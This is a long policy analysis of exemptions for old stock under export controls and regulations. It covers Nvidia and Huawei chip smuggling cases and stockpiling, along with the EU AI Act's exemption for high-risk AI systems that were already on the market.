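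The North Korean missile is the clearest example because the UN had restricted that country's weapons programme for many years. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) reports more than 290 foreign electronic parts in the wreckage. About half had readable date codes, and more than 75% of those were from 2021 to 2023, according to Militarnyi's *North Korean Missiles Used by Russia Contain Mostly US-Made Electronics, Analysis Finds*. That makes roughly 110 recent parts. The newest date code means the missile was assembled in March 2023 or later.

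A recent date code is much more informative than an old one. A genuine chip made in 2023 cannot have been in a warehouse in 2021, but one made in 2021 may have sat with a distributor in another country until a Russian buyer obtained it in 2023. Counting old codes therefore exaggerates how much of the supply came from stockpiling.

Codes are also easy to remove. Conflict Armament Research's *Russia develops guidance modules for air-dropped munitions* describes a concerted effort to remove markings from parts in newly made bomb-guidance units. If Russian manufacturers mainly remove the marks from new parts, the codes that remain readable will make their supplies look older than they are. A counterfeit chip may also carry a false date. Asia Business Daily's *'Juche 112 Year' Era Also Used* mentions claims that many of the foreign parts in the North Korean missile were counterfeit.

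Even a genuine recent code does not show who broke the law. The manufacturer may have lawfully sold the chip to a distributor, which then resold it. In The Record's *Ukraine's drone whisperers*, Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research explains that investigators need to know which distributors handled a part and which customer it was meant for. They must get this from sales records, starting with the manufacturer's.

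Russia's current rate of missile production makes it less likely that it is relying on chips from before the war. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's Kh-101 missiles become deadlier, debris analysis shows* (2026), a Ukrainian military researcher estimates that Russia builds 40 to 50 Kh-101s a month and fires some within weeks. At that rate, it needs parts for about 500 missiles a year. A stockpile from early 2022 would have had to be very large to last this long, but this argument is rough without a count of what Russia held then.

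### How precise a test has to be

Inspectors need more precise dating when goods were produced close to the cut-off date. Radiocarbon dating can easily tell 1988 ivory from 2018 ivory. It would be of little use in the first year after a ban, because an elephant killed six months after the cut-off date could appear to have died a year before it.

Carbon-14 dating of ivory is also becoming harder. If the trend in the elephant hairs continued unchanged, F would have reached 1.0 in about 2021, close to its level before the nuclear tests. A single reading might then not show whether ivory came from an elephant killed this year or from the early 1950s. Testing several layers of the ivory would still help, because carbon-14 levels changed a lot during a modern elephant's life.

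Most goods can't be dated this way. Radiocarbon dating cannot distinguish new refrigerant from recycled, because manufacturers normally make both from fossil fuels, which contain no carbon-14. A copy of an AI model also has no physical age, and anyone can change the date on a computer file.

Measuring the total avoids this problem, but only if the substance ends up somewhere scientists can measure it. CFC-11 mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a dozen sites were enough to estimate emissions for the whole world. No similar measurement exists for chips in warehouses. Air samples could point to eastern Asia, but investigators still had to talk to company executives to find out who was using the gas.

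## Court files, teardowns and stock estimates: AI chips under export controls

American export controls on AI chips restrict exports, re-exports and transfers, not the chips themselves, so a Chinese company may keep chips that it lawfully imported before a restriction began. Those chips are the exempt stock. The exemption depends on when a chip entered China, not on its age, so an Nvidia H100 that has been in an American warehouse since 2023 is as restricted as one made last month. A date code like those on parts in Russian weapons cannot show when a chip entered China.

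To pass off a newer chip as exempt, someone would have to claim that it arrived before the restriction. Prosecutors have described several ways of getting chips into China illegally, but none of the cases below depends on such a claim. It is less clear whether the older chips make later arrivals hard to notice.

### What the controls restrict

The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. They stopped Nvidia from selling China its best chip, the A100, and its upcoming H100, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, revised the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*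 (2023), after Nvidia had produced chips that fell within them. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more capable version of the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, officials presumed they would refuse licences for such chips. They now review applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case.

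The new policy resembles a type-based exemption, because it covers only products that were on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule but lets Nvidia make new units of them for China. To guard against the sale of a redesigned chip under the old name, the policy requires the exporter to explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch and an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

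Another rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers chips outside China. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence if a data centre could give companies based in China and certain other countries more computing power than about 570 of the most powerful chips the January policy allows. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal.

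Because the limits have moved, some Nvidia chips in China can be lawful old stock and others cannot.

| Nvidia chip | When exporters could lawfully send it to China | Could one in China be lawful old stock? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 | Yes |
| A800, H800 | Until October 2023 | Yes |
| H20 | At first; by September 2025 the government had banned it and then promised licences | Yes |
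| H100, H200 | Not before the policy change of January 2026; since then only with a licence | No |

### Buying before the deadline

Part of the exempt stock comes from companies that bought chips before export controls applied to them. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that owns the AI company DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. CSIS, citing the Financial Times, estimates that High-Flyer's two data centres cost about $180 million. High-Flyer used computing power for trading, so it had a reason to buy the chips even if it did not expect export controls.

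A much larger purchase followed the first controls. American officials had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip for the new limits, not knowing that it could alter chips it had already made. Each chip contains electrical fuses for switching off faulty parts. Nvidia blew some of these fuses in the A100 to slow its connections to other chips without reducing its processing power. The resulting chip, the A800, was legal to export. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, needed some redesign in addition to blown fuses.

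Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the limits until October 2023. Nvidia's revenue from China exceeded $9 billion in the 12 months to the end of that October. This total is an upper bound on its AI chip sales there, because it includes products that customers seldom use for AI. Precise figures for the A800 and H800 are not public.

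Buying the A800 and H800 was lawful, and it seems to have left smugglers with little business, as the refrigerant model would predict. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while these chips were available.

Buyers can acquire a large stock in the few weeks between the announcement of export controls and the compliance deadline, as estimates for high-bandwidth memory suggest. The United States announced its controls on this memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates. They put Samsung's total at 11.4 million stacks and the total from all suppliers at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. The estimates rely on supply-chain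 data from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

Other accounts also describe a large Huawei stockpile, but they indicate that Huawei bought it over a longer period. TechPowerUp's *Huawei Obtained Two Million Ascend 910B Dies from TSMC* (2025) dates most of the buying to between August and December 2024. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) reports CSIS's estimate that Huawei had enough memory for more than a year of production. The longer period is plausible because the press had reported for months that controls were coming.

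The purchases only partly fit the definition of stockpiling. Samsung sold the memory to other Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. Huawei is subject to its own restrictions, so a sale before the deadline could be lawful even if the later transfer to Huawei was not.

Some memory also reached China after the deadline. Patel and colleagues allege that intermediaries supplied chips that did not work but had high-bandwidth memory attached, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory. Because the companies' revenues returned to normal, Patel and colleagues believe this trade stopped in 2025 after they exposed it. In this account, the sellers disguised controlled memory as part of another product and made no claim about its age.

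### Machines for making chips

Chinese companies have also stockpiled manufacturing equipment. When the United States restricts a type of tool, Japan and the Netherlands often follow about six months later or not at all. During the delay, Chinese factories can order several years' worth of Japanese or Dutch machines. Patel and colleagues report that many important Japanese suppliers get well over 40% of their revenue from China. CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, but the United States had still not done so by September 2025. Huawei bought almost no chip-making tools in 2022 and spent $7.3 billion on them in 2024.

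Machines that remain legal because factories can use them to make older kinds of chip pose a different problem. One is ASML's NXT:1980, a Dutch scanner that prints circuit patterns on silicon. China may import it, and certain factories of SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, may have it too. But the scanner can also make 7-nanometre-class chips, which include Huawei's AI processors. As with refrigerant imported to service old air conditioners, the buyer can put the scanner to a different use after importing it.

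The evidence that factories have done this is indirect. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips, so it must be using some capable machines. Patel and colleagues write of the "possible diversion" of more than $30 billion of imported equipment, but they do not trace any particular scanner from an older production line to an advanced one. If SMIC used scanners that the rules let it buy for any purpose, it may not have needed to make a false claim.

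### What teardowns found in Huawei's processors

In a teardown, engineers open a product and identify its parts. In October 2024 the Ottawa research firm TechInsights found that Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip contained dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The Korea Times' *TSMC tech in Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain* (2024) describes the finding as evidence of possible loopholes in American sanctions.

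A year later TechInsights opened several samples of the newer 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that they too contained TSMC dies, along with an older generation of high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in 2024, not "a more recently manufactured die," and that it had since halted production and sales of those chips. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* also interprets the finding as a sign that Huawei was using stockpiled parts.

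A stock count can test TSMC's explanation. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 910Bs, which have one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which have two.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If TSMC had made every die, Huawei would have used about 2 million by the end of 2025, or somewhat more, but SMIC made some of them. On the higher estimate of the stock, Huawei would still have had several hundred thousand TSMC dies left, so it is unsurprising that the 2025 samples contained them. On the lower estimate, the stock would have nearly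 run out.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to last no more than nine months. If processors made well after mid-2026 still contain TSMC dies of this design, old stock will be a less convincing explanation. Investigators would need a reliable production date for each processor, since Huawei could have built it in 2025 and sold it later.

But these dies were never exempt stock. A post on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, cites TSMC's statement that it has not supplied Huawei directly since September 2020. Huawei obtained the dies later through shell companies that ordered them without revealing the real customer. *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, published by Tom's Hardware, quotes CSIS's conclusion that the shipments violated American export controls. TSMC stopped supplying the intermediary and informed the American authorities.

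The dies were therefore old when TechInsights found them in 2025, but they were illegal from the start. TSMC's reply supports its claim that it had stopped supplying them, but is irrelevant to whether the original sales were lawful. The memory in the same processors, however, may be exempt if Samsung and SK Hynix shipped it before the December 2024 deadline. The published findings do not establish whether they did. An older generation of memory is only weak evidence of an early sale, because factories can keep making older designs.

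Patel and colleagues also believe that TSMC has made a newer server processor for Huawei using a more advanced 5-nanometre process. That processor could not have come from a stock of 7-nanometre AI dies. Their account suggests that the use of shell companies continued, but it rests on their own analysis.

### Relabelled chips and dummy servers

Court cases show more clearly how Nvidia chips reached China illegally. On 8 December 2025, American officials announced the results of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes two sets of conduct that differ in legal status.

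Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in payments came from China.

The relabelling is so far only an allegation, and it is made against other people. Prosecutors say associates of the owner of a New York technology company bought chips through intermediaries who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. They allege that workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN," and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Prosecutors also charged the head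 of a Virginia technology company, who allegedly helped organise inspections of the goods and mislead the authorities about the customer.

Prosecutors brought a much larger case than Gatekeeper in March 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, claiming that it would use them itself. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent many of them on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025. That $510 million is about 6% of Nvidia's revenue from China in the whole year when the A800 and H800 were legal.

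The manufacturer was Super Micro Computer, which is not a defendant. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the company's compliance staff recorded 2,107 of the servers during a check in August 2025. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. The defendants allegedly moved serial-number labels onto the replicas and tried to deceive Commerce Department inspectors with them too.

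One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea strengthens the case that the scheme existed, though it does not prove every detail of the indictment. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges against him (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and prosecutors have yet to prove them.

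| Case | What prosecutors say was false | Legal stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | The type of goods and their recipients | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| "SANDKYAN" chips | The brand, the type of goods and the customers | Charges, December 2025 |
| Super Micro servers | The final user and the location of the servers | One guilty plea and one not-guilty plea; a third defendant is at large |

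Other cases are similar. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged plan to send chips to China through Thailand. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips entered China. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases and reports several guilty pleas and a ruling that excluded key evidence.

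All this is ordinary smuggling. Relabelling an H100 as a generic computer part is like labelling CFC-12 as HFC-134a. The server case is closer to the diversion of "transit" CFCs in the 1990s, since the paperwork had the right product but the wrong final user. An old-stock claim would have been useless for these chips because China had no lawful older stock of them. Exporters could not lawfully send H100s, H200s or B300s there in the years concerned.

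The dummy servers are still relevant to item-based exemptions, which often rely on counts and serial numbers. If the allegations are true, the defendants prepared for both checks, and an inspector could have correctly counted 2,107 boxes without learning how many were working servers. An inspector could detect the dummies by switching on a random sample and reading the serial numbers stored inside the chips.

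### Do lawful chips hide later arrivals?

An older lawful stock could make smuggled chips hard to detect. Suppose a Chinese data centre bought 5,000 H800s in September 2023 and another 1,000 through smugglers in 2024. All 6,000 are the same model, so a visitor would need purchase records or a list of serial numbers to tell that 1,000 were illegal. American inspectors also have much less access to data centres in China than in a country such as Malaysia.

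DeepSeek is the best-known example of a possible mixture. It said it trained its V3 model on H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours. CSIS points out that the company would have had reason to conceal any H100s, since disclosing them would mean admitting to activity that is illegal under American law. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, claimed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H100s, along with 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s.

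The technical evidence partly supports DeepSeek's account. The analyst Ben Thompson noted that many of the company's methods suit chips with slow connections to each other, the H800's main weakness. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to develop those methods. DeepSeek therefore probably used many H800s, but it could also have owned H100s and used them for other work.

If SemiAnalysis is right, DeepSeek's statement about V3 may have drawn attention away from illegal chips. This would count as laundering only if the company presented H100s as H800s or late H800s as early ones, and the available evidence does not show that it did either.

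Stockpiles may well explain most of the older Nvidia chips in China. Nvidia earned over $9 billion there in one year when the A800 and H800 were legal, and it sold the H20 after that. Even in SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek, 50,000 of the 60,000 chips were models that exporters could once legally send to China. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, so a powerful new Chinese model does not prove that its developer had illegal chips in China. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained its Seed models on an American cloud service.

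The stockpile argument fails for the H100 and for H200s that arrived before 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the firm's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the total is roughly a million chips. But the summary does not explain how SemiAnalysis arrived at the figure, and it is unclear whether "restricted" covers chips such as the H800, which the United States restricted only after Nvidia had sold many of them. The estimate could therefore include a good deal of lawful old stock.

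Nvidia's public actions suggest it treats diversion as a problem with particular customers. In May 2025, Commerce officials asked Nvidia for records about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible diversion. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. In November 2026, it announced a new compliance officer who would report to the chief executive and the board. The Justice Department did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia in its public statement on Megaspeed, and Nvidia is not a defendant in the Super Micro case.

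Estimates of Huawei's memory supply show how much new memory could pass as old stock. Patel and colleagues' figures imply about eight stacks of memory for each 910C. Even if every Ascend processor from 2024 and 2025 had used eight, Huawei would have needed only about 10.5 million of the 13 million stacks. Yet Patel and colleagues expected China to run short of memory by the end of 2025. Other Chinese chipmakers may have bought the remaining 2.5 million stacks, or Huawei may have lost some in manufacturing. That gap is enough memory for about 300,000 processors, so smugglers could bring in a large amount before stockpiling could no longer explain the total.

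The check should become easier as the stock runs down. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. If Huawei made many more than that after its foreign memory ran out, it would have to be getting memory from somewhere else, or CXMT would have to be making more stacks than they expected. Epoch AI, a research group, still considered memory the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026.

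The H200 is a better test of whether lawful sales help smuggled chips pass as legal, because its legal status changed on a known date. Before January 2026, an H200 in China was evidence of an illegal export. Now its owner can say it was exported under a licence. The Wire China points out that President Trump announced the change on the same day that officials announced Operation Gatekeeper. The chips in that case included H200s.

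So far the lawful supply of H200s in China seems too small to hide many prohibited chips. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports that Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. A Chinese data centre with thousands of H200s at that time would have struggled to explain them as lawful imports.

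Far more AI chips have been approved for sale to China than delivered. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies applied to send 3.4 million chips and got permission for about a quarter. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates these approvals to the six months from December 2025 to May 2026. But the government's records label the entries "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

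Confirmed deliveries are the right measure of lawful stock. An analyst who counted approvals instead could accept hundreds of thousands of chips that no licensed exporter had sent. Licences also name the buyers, so smuggled chips would be easiest to pass off as lawful at a company that already had permission, such as Tencent, which could lawfully buy up to 150,000 chips. There is no public evidence that anyone has exploited this possible weakness.

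The November 2026 rule contains two short-lived exemptions that sellers might also abuse. Goods already on their way when the rule took effect have until 21 December 2026 to arrive, so an exporter could backdate a shipping document to qualify. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, so a data centre could backdate a customer's contract. A January 2025 rule, which the government later abandoned, also had a clause protecting certain shipments, according to JD Supra.

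The shipping exemption gives less room for stockpiling than the memory controls did. Under those controls, Samsung had four weeks after the announcement to send new shipments. The 2026 rule took effect three days after its announcement, and any shipment that had not left by then was not exempt. The data centres have longer than three days, and the computing power they provide involves no cargo for customs officers to inspect. Checking whether a Chinese customer was using a data centre before 19 November would require access logs and bills.

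## Legal texts: the EU exemption for high-risk AI systems already on the market

Article 111(2) of the EU's AI Act contains an exemption for high-risk AI systems that are already on the market when the main rules take effect. Inspectors can count chips, but a supplier can copy an AI system at almost no cost, so the size of such an exemption depends mostly on its wording.

### What the article exempts

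High-risk systems are those used for listed purposes, such as hiring, or in regulated products that an outside body must assess. The company that supplies the system, called the provider, must manage the system's risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and ensure that the system is accurate and robust. The provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements.

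Under Article 111(2), none of this applies to a system that was on the market before the cut-off date, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the company that sells the system and the employers and hospitals that use it. Practices that the Act bans are not exempt.

The exemption expires only for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mention a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI in certain large EU computer systems.

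### Did the cut-off dates move?

The exemption's original cut-off date was 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until it had confirmed that technical standards were ready. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, chose fixed dates instead, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For part of 2026 it was unclear whether the cut-off date would move too.

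The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May, gave the postponed dates for the duties in one paragraph but still gave 2 August 2026 as the cut-off date in the next. The law firm Slaughter and May concluded that the exemption would not protect systems launched between August 2026 and December 2027, which would make the delay less useful to businesses planning to launch then. Campaigners assumed the opposite. In June, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper by digital rights groups, warned that systems launched before 2 December 2027 could escape the duties.

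The final text supports the campaigners' reading. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old cut-off date. It replaced the fixed date in Article 111(2) with "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113." Chapter III contains the high-risk duties, which now start on two different dates.

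| Type of high-risk system | Original start of duties | Original cut-off date | New start of duties and cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 |

For AI in regulated products, the amendment therefore postponed the duties by one year but the cut-off date by two.

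Cuatrecasas reads the new text this way, and so does Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) for the listed uses. The drafting is slightly careless, because Article 113 gives the new dates only to the first three sections of Chapter III. Other parts of the chapter apply earlier, so someone could argue that the cut-off date is earlier too. That argument looks weak, because those three sections contain the main high-risk duties and the lawmakers explained that the exemption covers systems on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply.

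The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But companies may still see the old date in them. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidelines as a draft after the amendment.

### One customer before the date, a thousand after

EU laws begin with numbered recitals, which explain the lawmakers' reasons and help courts interpret the articles. According to Recital 39 of the 2026 regulation, if one unit of a high-risk AI system was lawfully on the EU market before the cut-off date, later units of the same "type and model" are also exempt as long as the design remains unchanged.

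Suppose a company sells a hiring system to one retailer in November 2027 and to a thousand other employers over the next five years. If the design stays the same, all 1,001 copies are exempt. Under the EU's usual unit-by-unit rule for products, only the retailer's copy would be exempt. Recital 39 sets no limit on the number of copies, whereas American regulators capped the number of new glider trucks with old engines.

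The first customer does not have to pay, because the Act counts supplying a system free of charge in the course of business as placing it on the market. A first unit can also qualify by being "put into service," which includes a company's use of its own system. A retailer that builds a hiring tool for itself in 2027 might therefore be able to sell it to other employers as an exempt system in 2029.

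The first unit must have been lawful, and neither a sale in the United States nor a real-world trial under the Act's testing rules counts towards the exemption. However, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, points out that it can be hard to tell a test from a launch. For example, companies often give selected customers a private preview of a new version. A company would normally prefer to call the preview a test, since a launch can bring more duties. Shortly before the cut-off date, however, it would have a reason to call it a launch, so that the system qualifies for the exemption.

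The deadline for public authorities may also limit the exemption in practice. If the hiring company also sells to city councils, it must offer them a compliant version by August 2030. It could then sell that version to everyone, or keep selling the old one to private employers.

A recital cannot override the article it explains. Article 111(2) itself covers "systems" that have been placed on the market, without mentioning types, models or later units. A court could easily read "system" to mean a design, as recital 39 does, but no court has yet ruled on this. The 2026 regulation also did not add "type and model" to the Act's defined terms, so two versions sold under the same name could count as one model or two.

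### Criticism of the exemption

Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported the main criticisms while the delay was still under negotiation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole." Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that a hiring system launched before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if nobody substantially alters it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that a large share of high-risk systems launched by then would never have to comply.

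Caroli is right that the text sets no end date for the exemption of systems sold only to private customers. Vranken's prediction is less certain because it depends on how long suppliers can avoid major changes to their systems. A simple scoring program on an employer's own server might run for many years without a major change. A system built on another company's AI model may not, because AI companies regularly retire old models and the supplier then has to switch to a new one.

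Lagodinsky and Vranken also warned of a race to market. The final text gave companies about 16 months between publication and the first cut-off date. Launching a system in that time is equivalent to stockpiling, and it is lawful. It is also much cheaper than stockpiling refrigerant, because an AI company needs only one customer for its system to qualify for the exemption, while a refrigerant dealer has to buy and store every exempt cylinder.

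But to keep the exemption, a company that launches early has to go on selling essentially the same design. That is unattractive for a product that is improving quickly, especially if competitors are free to improve theirs. The incentive to launch early is strongest for companies with a mature product that they expect to sell for years, or one that would be expensive to bring up to the new standard.

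### The reply from lawmakers and industry

The lawmakers' main reason for the delay was that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to show compliance. The European Parliament and Council added that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures. The exemption itself was meant more broadly to provide legal certainty, give companies time to adapt and let people continue using existing systems, according to the original Act's explanation, reproduced on the European Commission's page *Recital 177*.

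Late standards are a good reason to postpone the duties but a weak reason to exempt older systems permanently, because the suppliers of those systems can also use the standards once they exist. EDRi also disputes that the delay creates legal certainty, and argues that timely guidance and better-funded authorities would have done more to provide it.

Continuity is a stronger argument for the exemption. A hospital that relies on a system could suffer if the supplier withdrew it instead of paying for compliance. Some duties may also be hard to meet once a system is on the market, for example if the supplier kept poor records of its training data. These problems are like the cost of refitting an old factory in Shavell's model.

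However, a supplier pays most of these costs once per design, while the harm that compliance prevents grows with the number of customers. Suppose that bringing a hiring system into compliance costs €200,000 and prevents €2,000 of harm per customer. The exemption makes sense if the system has one customer, but with a thousand customers, compliance would prevent €2 million of harm, ten times its cost. The argument for exempting existing systems therefore weakens with each new sale, but the exemption stays the same.

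EU product law ordinarily exempts individual units already on sale, not whole designs, so supporters would be only partly right to say that it spares what is already on the market. In *Placing software on the market*, a post on a software mailing list, one contributor reads the EU's Blue Guide on product rules to mean that each download is a separate product. On that reading, every copy of the hiring system downloaded after the cut-off date would have to comply.

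Medical-device law offers a closer precedent. CERRE cites official guidance on a transitional rule for devices certified under older EU directives. That rule also depends on whether the device has changed significantly. But those devices had passed an assessment under the earlier law, while an exempt hiring system may never have been officially assessed.

### What counts as a significant change?

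Article 111(2) does not define a significant change, but under recital 177 of the original Act, the term is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification," which the Act does define. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under recital 128, a new operating system or software architecture can qualify, but changes from learning that continues after sale do not if the provider planned for them and assessed them in advance.

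This definition is hard to apply to exempt systems because they did not need a conformity assessment, so there may be no record of which changes the provider planned for. It is also unclear how a change can affect compliance if the system never had to comply. On a strict reading, almost any change to accuracy or bias could meet the definition, since no assessment foresaw it. On a more lenient reading, a change would count if it made the system riskier than it was before. CERRE identifies the same missing baseline in general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, that were never assessed for a high-risk use.

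CERRE also describes several changes to a hiring system that ranks candidates for entry-level jobs in shops. It considers the first change below likely to be substantial and the others ambiguous.

| Change | Reason to call it significant | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| The employer also uses the system to assess staff for promotion, and adds analysis of candidates' videos | It adds a new use, new data and a new function | The provider might have planned for it |
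| The employer uses it for all jobs, not just entry-level ones | It affects more people | The data and functions stay the same |
| The employer regularly retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | The data are of the same kind, and retraining is routine |
| The employer changes the scoring weights and lowers the score needed for the shortlist | The system's risks may change | The code and training data stay the same, and the supplier provided these settings |
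| The supplier replaces the underlying AI model | The accuracy of its predictions may change a great deal | The supplier might have planned for it |

In several of these cases the employer, not the supplier, makes the change. Under the Act, someone who substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. An employer's modification would therefore probably end the exemption for its own copy but not for the supplier's other customers.

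A system can also behave differently without any change to its own design. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to watch for signs of deterioration afterwards. The second system sets its alarms partly according to the first system's risk scores, so the alarms may become less reliable if the first supplier recalibrates those scores. If the second system was exempt, it seems to remain exempt, because its design is unchanged.

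Gradual change is another problem, as it was with coal plants whose owners replaced them part by part. A company could retrain its hiring system every month for five years without any single change seeming significant, yet the final version might rank candidates very differently from the first. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, but notes that this would add to companies' compliance burden.

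A technical test would not remove the need for judgement. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, write that there is no objective point at which an altered AI model becomes a distinct one. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to predict how further training will change a model's behaviour. Their study is about general-purpose models, which come under separate rules, but many hiring systems are built on them.

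Recital 39 is ambiguous about minor changes. Later units remain exempt "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged," but only a "significant change" brings in the full duties. A company that corrects a minor fault in 2028 has changed the design, but hardly significantly. Article 111(2) mentions only significant changes, so minor corrections should probably not end the exemption. A stricter reading would make the exemption almost useless for software, which normally needs regular updates.

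### Does the exemption discourage safety updates?

Suppose the hiring company discovers in 2029 that its system gives older applicants unfairly low scores. Correcting this might require retraining the model on different data, which could count as a significant change. The company would then have to bring the whole system into compliance. It could avoid this by leaving the fault in place, although it might still face discrimination claims.

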